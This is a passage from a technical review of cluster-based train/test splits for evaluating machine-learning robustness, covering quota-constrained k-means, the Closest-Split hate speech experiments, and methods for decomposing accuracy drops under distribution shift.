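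The linear kernel compares only averages, so in the last row it gives a distance of zero between the pair 0 and 10 and the pair 1 and 9, even though the first pair is more spread out. A Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off with squared distance, gives a positive distance. Napoli and White tried both kernels but later judged their setting for the Gaussian kernel inappropriate, because it makes similarity fall too quickly when embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. They recommend dividing the squared distance by the number of dimensions.

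Napoli and White want a large distance because of a bound from domain adaptation theory. A model's error on the held-out part is at most the sum of its error on the training part, the MMD, and a further term that depends partly on how well a single model could do on both parts. A larger MMD raises this bound but does not necessarily increase the error. If the two parts differ mainly in image resolution, for example, a classifier that ignores resolution will do equally well on both.

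### Assigning examples with a linear programme

Ordinary k-means assigns each example to its nearest centre, which would break the quotas. Napoli and White replace that step with a linear programme, which finds the cheapest assignment that satisfies a set of linear constraints. Let $u_i$ be 1 if example $i$ goes to the held-out side and 0 if it goes to the training side, and let $d_{iV}$ and $d_{iT}$ be its squared distances from the two centres. The programme minimises

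$$\sum_i\bigl[u_i\,d_{iV}+(1-u_i)\,d_{iT}\bigr]$$

under the constraint that the values of $u_i$ in each class add up to the required number. If the researcher wants to hold out 20% of the data, this is 20% of the class, rounded to a whole number. A solver may treat each $u_i$ as any value between 0 and 1, because the structure of the constraints guarantees a solution in whole numbers.

With only two sides, the solution is to rank the examples in each class by $d_{iV}-d_{iT}$ and hold out those with the smallest values until the quota is met. Suppose again that 0 and 1 are one class and 9 and 10 the other, and that half of each class must be held out. If the centres start at 0 for the held-out side and 10 for the training side, the differences are −100 and −80 in the first class and 80 and 100 in the second, so 0 and 9 are held out. The centres move to 4.5 and 5.5, the ranking stays the same,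 and the algorithm stops with a squared distance of 1 between the centres.

Either starting centre could become the held-out side, so Napoli and White solve the programme both ways and keep the result with the lower objective value. Each assignment is the best possible for the current centres, which Wecker and colleagues' swaps do not guarantee. Like ordinary k-means, both methods can stop at a poor split. For large datasets, Napoli and White estimate the kernel distances from a random sample of examples. Their largest dataset has 455,954 images, so a full table of similarities would have about 200 billion entries.

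Pintelas and Livieris use a similar ranking but give each class its own centres. They describe each image by the class probabilities a pretrained network assigns to it, split each class at random in a fixed ratio such as 30 to 70, and average the probabilities on each side. They then rank the images in each class by how much closer they are to one average than to the other, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (a distance between probability distributions), and reassign them in the same ratio. They repeat this until the gap between the averages stops growing.

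Using separate centres for each class brings back the problem of joining clusters across classes. Each class starts from its own random division, so the training set could contain red 3s and green 8s even though the class shares are exact. Shared centres make this less likely if colour affects the embeddings of both digits similarly.

Pintelas and Livieris also offer a way to weaken the shift without changing the split's size or class balance. After finding the most divergent split, a researcher randomly swaps a fraction $\zeta$ of the training images in each class with the same number of test images from that class. With 300 training and 700 test images in a class and $\zeta=0.2$, 60 images move in each direction, which on average reduces the distance between the mean vectors to 71% of the original.

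### Choosing between models with a cluster split

Napoli and White use their split to choose between models rather than to test them. Developers usually train several versions of a network with different hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and keep the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set, which is data held out for this purpose. If they expect the data to shift in deployment, a shifted validation set may help them choose a version that stays accurate.

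The experiment covered six datasets, each with several known domains. Thomas and Ghadiyaram also used three of them: VLCS, PACS and Terra Incognita. The fourth was Camelyon17, the source of the *WILDS* tumour images from five hospitals. The other two were Humpbacks, which contains underwater recordings, some with whale calls, from four locations, and SVIRO, which contains images of the back seats of ten car models.

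Napoli and White trained 5,160 models, using ResNet-18 for all datasets except the whale recordings. They tested the models on a domain that was not used in the split. For VLCS, PACS and Terra Incognita, they also gave the models unlabelled images from the test domain during training.

They compared five ways of making the validation set: a random split, holding out a whole domain, mix-up (which blends held-out examples), and cluster splits with the linear and Gaussian kernels. As an upper reference, called the oracle, they chose the model using labelled data from the test domain, which would not normally be available. The table shows average test accuracy over the six datasets. The share of the gap closed is the average after rescaling each dataset so that the random split scores 0% and the oracle 100%.

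| Validation set | Accuracy of the chosen model (%) | Share of gap closed (%) | Accuracy if the oracle chooses from the same models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.7 | 0 | 80.1 |
| Mix-up | 75.2 | 10 | 79.9 |
| One domain left out | 75.6 | 28 | 76.9 |
| Clusters, Gaussian kernel | 77.0 | 47 | 80.2 |
| Clusters, linear kernel | 77.7 | 55 | 80.4 |

The cluster splits close about half the gap between random and oracle selection. Napoli and White count a difference as significant only if the two 95% intervals do not overlap. By this strict criterion, the cluster splits are significantly better than the random split, but not significantly better than leaving a domain out. For the linear kernel, their lead over leaving a domain out is 27 points with a standard error of about 13, which would be borderline significant in a direct comparison. For the Gaussian kernel, the lead is well within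 the margin of error.

The results also vary between datasets. The linear cluster split closed 90% of the gap on VLCS but only 18% on the whale recordings. Leaving a domain out did slightly better than the linear split on PACS and SVIRO.

### Better selection or better training data

Each way of splitting changes both the training set and the validation set, so a better result could come from either. To separate the two effects, Napoli and White used the oracle to select among the models trained under each split (last column of the table). The cluster splits then reach 80.2% and 80.4% accuracy, about the same as the random split's 80.1%. Their training sets are therefore no better on average, and Napoli and White attribute the whole gain to better model selection.

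Leaving a domain out reaches only 76.9% with the oracle, because the models train on fewer domains. Selection using the left-out domain came within 1.3 points of its oracle result on average, compared with 2.7 points for the linear clusters, 3.2 for the Gaussian ones and 5.4 for the random split. By this measure, a left-out domain was the best guide for choosing among the available models, but its overall accuracy was lower because the models themselves were worse. The measure is rough, since on PACS selection using the left-out domain gave a better model than the oracle did (83.7% against 82.2%), but the order of the splits stays the same without PACS.

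This weakens one of Napoli and White's conclusions, that maximising the MMD works better than trying to imitate the type of shift in the test data. The figures could be explained equally well by the fact that a cluster split keeps examples from every domain in training, while leaving a domain out does not. The experiment did not test whether someone with domain labels could do as well by choosing hyperparameters on a left-out domain and then retraining on all the domains.

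Napoli and White balanced the cluster splits for VLCS, PACS and Terra Incognita by domain as well as by class, so these splits relied on domain labels. When they removed the domain constraint on VLCS, accuracy with the linear kernel fell from 76.9% to 72.4%, compared with 70.7% for a random split. The share of the gap closed fell from 90% to about 25%. With the Gaussian kernel, accuracy hardly changed (75.2% and 75.1%), and on Camelyon17 the splits without the domain constraint did slightly better. Even without the constraint, the training procedure used equal numbers of examples from each domain, so the experiment does not show how the method performs when no domain labels are available.

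The choice of features mattered less. Napoli and White normally fine-tuned the network on all the available training and validation data before clustering its features. Skipping this step changed accuracy on VLCS from 76.9% to 75.6% with the linear kernel and from 75.2% to 76.4% with the Gaussian kernel, and neither difference was significant. A pretrained encoder may therefore be good enough without fine-tuning, although they compared the two on only one dataset. They also suggest, but did not test, choosing features to match an expected shift, such as colour histograms for differences in tissue staining or the background alone for wildlife photographs.

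### Whether a larger distance helps

If validation sets are useful because of a large MMD, then splits with a larger MMD should lead to better models. An earlier version of the paper, Napoli and White (2024), *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Domain Generalisation*, reports a rank correlation of 0.63 between MMD and test accuracy when all six datasets are pooled. Each dataset has only five ways of splitting to compare, so a correlation of at least 0.6 in either direction would occur by chance within a single dataset about a third of the time.

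The correlation was negative on one dataset. The text names PACS, but this does not fit the reported accuracies. On PACS, the random split led to the lowest accuracy of the five, and a random split should also have the lowest MMD. If the same point is lowest on both measures, a rank correlation over five points cannot be below zero. Terra Incognita is a more likely exception, because leaving a domain out produced an unusually large MMD there and tied for the lowest accuracy.

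The pooled correlation also confounds distance with the other differences between the methods. Two of the five methods are cluster splits, which have a large MMD by design and keep every domain in training. Comparing several cluster splits of different strengths, such as those produced by the swaps in *GeNeX*, would better isolate the effect of distance.

The method becomes weaker as the number of classes grows, because every class must be divided in the same ratio and each added constraint leaves less freedom to separate the two sides. Napoli and White found that the MMD between training and validation data fell as they increased the number of classes. At around 100 classes, the real test domain was further from the training data than the validation set was, so the split no longer covered a shift as large as the real one. Its MMD was still significantly higher than that of the other splits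 they compared.

Napoli and White also chose datasets and training methods for which the oracle did clearly better than random selection. They needed this gap to measure any improvement, but it means the figure of about half applies to problems with room for improvement. If nobody expects a shift, they recommend a random validation set.

They left out coloured digits, CelebA and Waterbirds for a different reason. In the 2024 version, they argue that k-means would separate the two colours of the digits perfectly, making the validation set more like the test set than it could be in practice. Leaving them out avoids an easy success, but the experiment then has no dataset with an annotated nuisance attribute to show what the chosen models had stopped relying on.

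### Keeping clusters whole

Exact quotas often require the algorithm to split a group of similar examples between the training and test sets. This is a particular problem when a dataset contains near-duplicates, such as successive video frames, because a classifier can do well on a test frame by remembering the training frame before it. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (Patil, Jain and Krishnan, 2026) keeps such groups together and lets the class shares vary slightly instead.

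One method embeds the images with DINOv2 and links any two whose embeddings are more similar than a threshold. Images connected by a chain of links form a cluster, and each cluster stays in one fold. If the source video of each image is known, the method keeps each video together and uses its average embedding. It then distributes the large clusters among the folds so that the class shares stay close to their targets, and fills the remaining space with small clusters. On VisDrone, a set of 10,209 images from drone videos, this produced 98.5% fewer near-duplicates across the split than a random split did.

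Patil and colleagues compared validation scores with scores on separate test data for object detection, in which a model locates and names objects in an image. The table gives mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100, for the same small network with ordinary training.

| Dataset | Random split, validation | Random split, test | Cluster split, validation | Cluster split, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
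| Wheat heads | 80.0 | 61.5 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| Drone images | 38.0 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 29.2 |
| Blood cells | 92.4 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.5 |

The test scores hardly depend on the split, except for a two-point gain on blood cells, but the cluster split gives validation scores much closer to the test scores than the random split does. On the wheat images, where the test data came from Asian sites absent from training, the cluster split still overestimated performance by 7.5 points, compared with 18.5 for the random split.

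Much of the improvement could come from removing near-duplicates rather than from any shift in a nuisance attribute. For the drone images, keeping each video on one side of the split might have worked as well, but Patil and colleagues do not report that comparison. The results are stronger evidence that cluster splits protect against inflated scores than that they imitate a new environment.

Keeping clusters whole can also make class balance impossible, because a class whose examples all fall into one cluster can appear on only one side of the split. *GRIMM* (2026) handles this case for enzymes, which it clusters by sequence and labels by function. It divides only classes with at least three clusters between training, validation and test data, in a ratio of roughly 80:10:10. Some classes with a single cluster go into a second test set, which contains functions absent from training. A classifier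 with a fixed list of labels cannot predict those functions, so the second test set measures how it responds to unknown classes and needs a separate score.

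## Holding out a region of the embedding space: the hate speech experiments

Enforcing exact quotas can break up clusters, but keeping clusters whole can upset the class balance. A researcher can often avoid both problems by clustering first and then looking for a set of clusters with the right number of examples from each class. In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) did this for hate speech detection, and also tried holding out a single region of the embedding space. Models with an F1 score of about 82 on random splits mostly scored below 25 when tested on such a region. The paper grew out of a master's thesis of the same name (Züfle, 2023), which gives exact figures for many results that the paper only plots.

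### Datasets, models and embeddings

Züfle and colleagues used two sets of social media posts labelled by people. The first has 22,317 Reddit comments, of which 23.5% are labelled as hate. The second, HateXplain, has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network, labelled as hateful (31%), offensive (29%) or normal (40%). An offensive post uses offensive terms without directing them at a person or group.

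The experiments used four language models: BERT-base, the smaller BERT-medium, HateBERT (a BERT model further pretrained on abusive Reddit comments) and RoBERTa (a similar model pretrained on over ten times as much text as BERT). All four had appeared by 2021 and are far smaller than current language models, with between 42 million and 355 million parameters according to the thesis.

Züfle and colleagues set aside 10% of each dataset as independent test data and fine-tuned each pretrained model on the remaining labelled posts. Each post's embedding was the final-layer vector for a special token that represents the whole text. In BERT-base, this vector has 768 numbers. They also made shorter embeddings of 10, 50 or 200 numbers, either by compressing the full ones with UMAP or by adding a narrow layer, called a bottleneck, before the classifier.

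Unlike a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which is trained without the labels of the dataset to be split, these encoders had already been trained on the labels of the posts they embedded, including the posts that later went into the test set.

K-means then clusters the posts of all classes together. Since fine-tuning separates the classes, one class usually dominates each cluster of Reddit comments. In HateXplain, however, many clusters contain similar numbers of hateful and offensive posts. Both splitting algorithms start from these clusters and aim for a test set that contains 10% of the data in the original class proportions.

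### Subset-Sum-Split

The first algorithm is named after the classic computer science problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Here, each cluster has one number for each class.

1. Calculate how many examples of each class the test set should contain.
2. Run k-means with three clusters and count the examples of each class in every cluster.
3. Find the set of clusters whose combined counts come closest to the target.
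4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every number of clusters up to 50. Keep the solution closest to the target, and prefer fewer clusters if there is a tie.
5. If the test set is still short, complete it with examples from another, randomly chosen cluster.

Suppose the target is 25 hateful comments and 75 others. If one cluster contains 5 hateful comments and 30 others, and a second contains 20 and 45, holding out both meets the target exactly.

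The chosen clusters can lie far apart in the embedding space, which brings back the problem of joining clusters across classes. For example, holding out hateful comments about religion together with harmless comments about disability would make the subject a misleading clue to the label.

### Closest-Split

The second algorithm holds out clusters that lie next to one another.

1. Run k-means, then calculate the centre of each cluster and the mean of all the centres.
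2. Start the test set with the cluster whose centre is furthest from that mean, measured by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. If the cluster is too large for the test set, try the next furthest.
3. Add the cluster nearest to any cluster already in the test set. Continue until the next addition would exceed the target.
4. Fill the remaining places with individual examples close to the test set.
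5. Repeat for 3 to 50 clusters and keep the version that needed the fewest individual examples.

If the target were 100 examples, and the furthest cluster contained 60, its nearest neighbour 30 and the next nearest 45, the algorithm would take the first two clusters and then add ten individual examples.

According to the *API reference* for splytters, a Python library that implements both algorithms, the paper describes step 4 as choosing examples close to the centre of any held-out cluster, but the released code measures distance to the mean of the whole test set.

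### Results on Reddit and HateXplain

For each model and type of embedding, Züfle and colleagues ran k-means with three random seeds and trained the model three times on each resulting split. They compared the results with those from three random splits of the same posts, also training three times on each.

On the random Reddit splits, all four models reached about 91% accuracy and an F1 score of about 82 for the hate class. Most versions of Subset-Sum-Split lowered accuracy to between 75% and 85%, but the results varied widely between clustering seeds, and one version using RoBERTa embeddings raised accuracy to 95%. Closest-Split lowered accuracy more consistently, usually to between 65% and 75%, and most F1 scores were between 0 and 25. A model that labelled every comment as harmless would have reached 76.5% accuracy with an F1 score of 0.

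The table shows F1 scores on HateXplain, averaged over its three classes, for splits made with 50-dimensional bottleneck embeddings. The last column gives the scores Züfle and colleagues measured on the independent data for the models trained on Closest-Split.

| Model | Random split | Subset-Sum-Split | Closest-Split | Closest-Split training, independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 66.0 | 49.1 | 27.1 | 64.8 |
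| BERT-medium | 60.2 | 47.1 | 21.6 | 60.8 |
| HateBERT | 66.3 | 50.8 | 21.7 | 64.8 |
| RoBERTa | 64.1 | 42.6 | 29.5 | 65.4 |

Accuracy on Closest-Split ranged from 28% to 34%, while always answering "normal" would give about 40%. The models' AUROC was close to 0.5, so they ranked the held-out posts no better than chance. A different decision threshold would not have helped much.

On independent data, the same models did about as well as models trained on a random split. Züfle and colleagues conclude that the Closest-Split training set contains enough information to learn the task. The thesis gives identical scores and standard errors for BERT-base and HateBERT on the independent data, so one of those rows is probably a copying error, but the results for the other two models also support the conclusion.

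### Splits made with another model's embeddings

Building a split for every model takes a lot of compute, and models are easier to compare on a shared test set. Züfle and colleagues therefore trained each model on the splits made with the other models' embeddings. The table shows the F1 scores on HateXplain.

| Trained model | BERT-base's split | BERT-medium's split | HateBERT's split | RoBERTa's split |
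|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 27.1 | 36.6 | 27.7 | 31.1 |
| BERT-medium | 28.2 | 21.6 | 26.3 | 29.7 |
| HateBERT | 32.1 | 38.5 | 21.7 | 32.4 |
| RoBERTa | 31.0 | 37.0 | 30.0 | 29.5 |

The models average 25 on their own splits and 32 on each other's, compared with 64 on random splits. Most of the difficulty therefore transfers between models, at least among these four, which have similar architectures and pretraining.

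The remaining seven points can still distort a comparison. BERT-medium is 15 points behind BERT-base on the split made with BERT-medium, but one point ahead on the split made with BERT-base. Researchers comparing models should therefore make the split with a model outside the comparison.

The difficulty transfers between models even though their test sets differ. The sets from BERT-base and HateBERT share 49% of their posts, and the other pairs share between 25% and 35%. Two random tenths of the data would share about 10% of their posts. With RoBERTa, changing only the clustering seed produced test sets that shared 18% of their posts on average, yet the scores stayed low. The embedding space therefore contains many sets of posts on which the models fail, and a low score on one set does not identify a specific weakness.

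### The effect of fine-tuning the encoder

Züfle and colleagues also made splits from the pretrained models' embeddings without fine-tuning, which is closer to how most cluster splits work. The table shows F1 scores for the hate class on Reddit under Closest-Split.

| Model | Random split | Full embeddings | UMAP, 10 numbers | UMAP, 50 numbers | UMAP, 200 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.0 | 65.4 | 85.7 | 86.5 | 82.3 |
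| BERT-medium | 81.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 | 88.7 | 85.4 |
| HateBERT | 82.3 | 80.7 | 82.8 | 76.9 | 80.5 |
| RoBERTa | 82.2 | 86.7 | 69.1 | 81.4 | 81.4 |

Half of these 16 splits were easier than a random one, and the hardest still gave an F1 score of 62.6. Subset-Sum-Split also had a much smaller effect without fine-tuning, with scores between 72 and 85. These results are closer to the modest average drops that Wecker and colleagues found with constrained k-means on pretrained word vectors. So holding out a distant region makes a model fail only if the region is distant in a space the model has already arranged by label.

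Züfle and colleagues consider fine-tuning necessary because it makes the clusters reflect features relevant to the task. But a test of nuisance attributes should leave most of these features unchanged. Fine-tuning also moves each post's embedding towards those of other posts with the same label, so the posts that remain between the classes are likely ones the model could not fit, perhaps because they are ambiguous or mislabelled.

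The choice of settings also favoured large drops. Züfle tried 14 combinations of embedding and algorithm on Reddit to find the hardest split, and kept six for HateXplain. The tests on independent data and with other models' splits used only the hardest of the six. This selection probably exaggerates the drop on HateXplain only slightly, because all three kinds of embedding produced very low scores under Closest-Split. Averaged over the four models, the F1 score was 25 with the bottleneck, 27 with UMAP and 29 with the full embeddings. The more important limitation is that a search for the hardest split gives little information about the size of a typical shift.

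### Posts between the classes

To see which posts Closest-Split had held out, Züfle and colleagues compressed the embeddings to two dimensions and plotted them. In the plot for RoBERTa on HateXplain, offensive posts are mostly on the left, normal ones in the middle and hateful ones on the right. The test posts are a mix of classes and lie between the normal and hateful regions. F1 scores were lower for classes whose test posts lay further from their training posts: 47.0 for hateful posts, 38.28 for normal posts and 11.88 for offensive posts. The pattern was the same for BERT on Reddit, where the held-out comments came from an area where hateful and harmless comments overlapped.

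The algorithm may make this outcome likely because it has to hold out one connected region with the same class proportions as the whole dataset. If fine-tuning has moved the classes apart, a region containing all of them will tend to lie where they meet.

Züfle and colleagues interpret the plots as evidence that the models fit their decision boundaries too closely to features of the training set. The posts may also be hard for any model of this kind, including one that has trained on similar posts. The published accuracies allow a rough check. If the pocket makes up a tenth of the data, a model's overall accuracy is

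$$A = 0.9\,A_{\text{rest}} + 0.1\,A_{\text{pocket}}.$$

BERT-base trained without the pocket was 72.4% accurate on validation posts from the training side and 29.7% accurate on the pocket, or 68.2% overall. BERT-base trained on a random split had almost the same overall accuracy (68.25%). If the random-split model was also 72.4% accurate outside the pocket, it must have been only about 30% accurate inside it, despite having trained on most of the pocket's posts. For BERT-medium, HateBERT and RoBERTa, the same calculation gives random-split accuracies of 14%, 36% and 26% on the pocket, compared with 28%, 30% and 34% for the versions trained without it.

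These estimates are imprecise, because an error of one percentage point in the accuracy outside the pocket changes the estimate inside it by nine points. But they average 27%, compared with 30% for the models that never trained on the pocket, so we see no sign that leaving those posts out of training did much harm. The good results on independent data also fit this explanation, since only about a tenth of the independent posts would resemble the pocket. Züfle and colleagues do not report how accurately a model trained on a random split labels pocket posts outside its training set, which would test the explanation directly.

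### Correlations with surface properties

If the held-out posts differed mainly in a nuisance attribute, splits that changed the attribute more should cause larger drops. Züfle and colleagues checked this for several properties across their Closest-Splits. In the table, a positive correlation means that a higher value goes with a larger drop, and an asterisk marks $p<0.05$.

| Property | Reddit | HateXplain |
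|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between training and test posts | 0.24 | −0.51* |
| Length of the test posts | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Rare words in the test posts | 0.13 | 0.44* |
| Keyword categories under-represented in training | 0.47* | 0.32* |
| Target communities under-represented in training | not available | 0.21 |
| Difference in the mix of Twitter and Gab posts | not available | 0.05 |

The keyword categories come from the lists of terms that the datasets' creators used to find posts. A category counts as under-represented if fewer than half of its occurrences are in the training set. Under-representation is the only property that correlates significantly with the drops on both datasets. It is plausibly a cause, since a model may not recognise hateful uses of terms that were rare in its training data, but on Reddit it accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the drops. Word overlap,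 the strongest factor on HateXplain, accounts for 26%.

The correlations also depend on how the analysis is done. The thesis correlates properties with F1 scores instead of drops, and reports 0.69 for the difference between platforms on HateXplain, where the paper reports 0.05. In one HateBERT split, 75% of the test posts came from Gab, compared with 46% of the whole dataset. This is a clear shift in a nuisance attribute, but about 43% of the remaining posts would still come from Gab, so the model had plenty of Gab posts to learn from. The change of platform alone is unlikely to explain scores close to chance.

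Züfle and colleagues conclude that no single surface property explains the drops and that their splits reveal weaknesses that would be hard to find otherwise. This does not establish that the weaknesses involve a hidden nuisance attribute, because posts near a decision boundary can be difficult for many reasons. If they are, no surface property would correlate strongly with the drop.

### The worst-case interpretation and later use

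Züfle and colleagues describe performance on their splits as an approximation of the worst case. They expect random splits to overestimate real-world performance and their own splits to underestimate it, and they advise against treating the results as representative of behaviour "in the wild". They hope models that do better on these splits will also cope better with real changes in the data, but they did not test this.

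Even "worst case" is only approximate, since neither algorithm searches for the test set with the lowest accuracy. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a 2026 review, advises researchers to choose a split according to the purpose of the evaluation and notes that no single choice is right for every purpose. Closest-Split is better suited to finding posts that confuse a classifier than to predicting its accuracy on a new platform.

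Züfle and colleagues released two of the HateXplain splits, made with BERT and RoBERTa embeddings, through GenBench, a shared collection of generalisation tests. Later use seems to have been limited. The splytters library lets researchers apply both algorithms to any embeddings, but according to its documentation, using them without fine-tuned embeddings is "an adaptation", and test sets from different seeds can be nearly disjoint. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) tests personalised language models in a related way, by clustering users instead of posts and holding out small, isolated clusters, but it uses neither algorithm.

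Newer hate speech models still have trouble with unfamiliar material. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues found that combinations of expressions unlike those in training remained difficult even when annotators had marked the target and type of attack within each post. But their result does not come from Closest-Split, and nobody appears to have published scores for recent large language models on Züfle and colleagues' splits. Testing these models could help explain the original drops in performance. A model that classifies posts from instructions alone trains on neither side of the split, so if it also did much worse on the held-out posts than on the others, the likely causes would be ambiguous wording or disputed labels.

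## What an accuracy drop can mean

A classifier can do worse on a held-out cluster than on a random test set for four common reasons. The test examples may be mislabelled or difficult. The posts that Closest-Split held out, for example, may have been difficult for any model, whatever it had trained on. The classifier may also have had fewer training examples, or too few that showed some relevant feature, such as a breed of cat. Or it may rely on a nuisance attribute, such as the sofa behind the cat. Robustness tests usually look for this last problem, but all four can contribute to the raw accuracy drop.

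### Two models and one set of test examples

A researcher can separate most of these causes by training a second model. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labelled photographs, and the held-out cluster contains 2,000 of them.

1. Set aside 500 photographs from the cluster and 500 from the rest of the data for scoring. Neither model trains on these.
2. Train one model, $C$, on the remaining 7,500 photographs from outside the cluster.
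3. Train another model, $M$, on 6,000 of those 7,500 photographs and the remaining 1,500 from the cluster. The cluster then makes up a fifth of its training data, as it does of the whole dataset.
4. Score both models on the 500 photographs from the cluster, $H$. Also calculate what $M$ would score on a random test set, $R$, by giving its accuracy inside the cluster a weight of 20% and its accuracy outside a weight of 80%.

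The class shares should match as well. The gap between the two headline scores then divides into two parts:

$$\text{Acc}(M,R)-\text{Acc}(C,H)=\bigl[\text{Acc}(M,R)-\text{Acc}(M,H)\bigr]+\bigl[\text{Acc}(M,H)-\text{Acc}(C,H)\bigr].$$

Suppose $M$ scores 94 on the random test and 85 on the cluster, while $C$ scores 70 on the cluster. Of the 24-point drop from 94 to 70, 9 points reflect harder examples, because $M$ loses them even though it trained on the cluster in its normal proportion. The other 15 reflect missing coverage, because they are lost only when the training set lacks the cluster. Training set size contributes to neither part, since both models trained on 7,500 examples. The researcher can measure the effect of size by training $M$ again on a smaller random sample.

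The 9 points slightly understate how hard the cluster is, because the random test includes the cluster. A score of 94 overall and 85 inside the cluster implies 96.25 outside it. Wrong labels can also add to either part of the drop. If annotators mislabelled a tenth of the cluster at random, both models lose points. But if they labelled every pug as a cat, $M$ can learn the mistake and $C$ cannot, so the error looks like missing coverage. Near-duplicates can also inflate the part attributed to missing coverage, so the researcher should keep each group of them on the same side of the split when dividing the cluster.

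With 500 test photographs, the standard error of each score is about two points, so a 15-point gap is far too large to be sampling noise, though a three-point gap could be. Training each model several times would show how much of the gap comes from random variation between training runs.

### Which comparison WILDS uses

Koh and colleagues had the same problem when they measured the drops in *WILDS*. They argue that both models should be tested on the same distribution. In their wheat dataset, for example, the task is to find wheat heads in photographs of fields, and the heads are harder to find where the crop is dense. A model will do worse in a test region with denser fields even if it was trained there.

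They describe five possible reference scores.

| Comparison | Reference model trains on | Reference test data |
|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test distribution | Test distribution |
| Mixed-to-test | Mixture of both distributions | Test distribution |
| Train-to-train | Training distribution | Training distribution |
| Average | Training distribution | All groups together, instead of the worst one |
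| Random split | Random sample of all the data | Random sample of all the data |

Koh and colleagues never use test-to-test, because it would need as many labelled examples from the test distribution as the original training set contains. For mixed-to-test, which needs fewer, they replace some of the training examples with examples from the test distribution and keep the training set at a similar size, as in the comparison between 85 and 70. The mixed model has to fit both distributions, so it may score lower than a model trained only on examples from the test distribution, and the measured gap may be too small. But a high score shows that a single model can handle both distributions.

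On the three datasets below, the gap cannot come from harder test examples, because both models face the same test distribution.

| Dataset | Score | Mixed training | Original training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads | Average accuracy over locations | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| Cell images from new experiments | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| Satellite images from later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |

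The 22.9-point drop on tumour images from a new hospital is a train-to-train figure, so it corresponds to the 24 points in the example rather than the 15. Koh and colleagues consider train-to-train acceptable when the training and test domains are interchangeable, as with the wildlife cameras, which they randomly assigned to training or test. Clusters are not interchangeable, because the splitting method selects them for their content, so a cluster split needs the mixed-to-test comparison.

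### Harder images in a domain generalisation benchmark

*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) reports scores that allow a rough version of this calculation on real data. The researchers used five image collections, each with several sources, such as photographs and sketches. In each collection, they trained models on all but one source and tested them on the remaining one.

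Teterwak and colleagues divided the test images using a CLIP model that had not been fine-tuned. For each image, they measured the cosine similarity between its embedding and the embedding of a caption containing the correct label, such as "a photo of a dog". They called an image well aligned if the score was above 0.21. The table shows average accuracy. CLIPood is a fine-tuning method that keeps the model close to its pretrained state. The reference model also trained on images from the test source.

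| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 91.0 | 75.8 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 |

CLIPood's raw drop is 27.6 points, but the reference model also loses 15.2. In the worked example, the steps from 91.0 to 75.8 to 57.1 give 15.2 points for harder images and 18.7 for the missing source. Much of the 18.7 comes from one collection, the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita, where the reference model scores 83.2 on the poorly aligned images and CLIPood scores 19.9. Without that collection, the averages are 90.4, 74.0 and 66.4, so harder images account for about 16 points and the missing source for about 8.

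These figures are approximate, because the reference model was trained on a different amount of data and possibly with a different method. Some of the difficulty was also visible in the images, since poorly aligned ones often showed the labelled object as a small part of a larger scene, such as a car in front of historic buildings.

Wrong labels would have added to the drop, but Teterwak and colleagues removed most of them. They inspected samples of 100 images at several alignment scores and found too many wrong labels below 0.15, so they discarded every image below that score. This removed 12.4% of the VLCS photographs. A cluster far from the rest of its class may need the same inspection before anyone interprets a model's accuracy on it.

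### Dividing the drop of a single model

The comparison so far requires a second model. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method, DISDE, that needs only one. It splits the model's accuracy drop into a part due to a change in the inputs and a part due to a change in how the label depends on them.

Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the test distribution, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ under each. A comparison of $R_P$ and $R_Q$ makes sense only for inputs that occur in both distributions. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution $S$, with density

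$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is largest where both densities are large. The increase in loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\bigl(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\bigr)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\bigl(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\bigr).$$

The three terms measure how much of the drop comes from a larger share of hard but familiar inputs, a change in the relation between inputs and labels, and poor performance on inputs that are rare or absent in training. To estimate them, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, then give more weight to inputs that are hard to assign to either set.

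A test of the method used census data to predict whether someone has a job. The table shows how many percentage points of the accuracy drop each term explains.

| Training data and test data | Hard but familiar inputs | Changed relation | Rare or unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, tested on Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25, tested on all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
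| Too many people up to 25, tested on all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

In each case, the largest term matched the shift that Cai and colleagues built in. The terms also suggested remedies. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. When the only problem was that the training data included too many young people, reweighting the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

Cai and colleagues state that the decomposition is not valid if the two distributions share no inputs. If a researcher holds out whole k-means clusters, $p$ or $q$ is zero at every point in the embedding space, so $S$ does not exist. A classifier trained to separate the two sides might still give weights that look usable near the boundary, but they would come from the classifier's errors.

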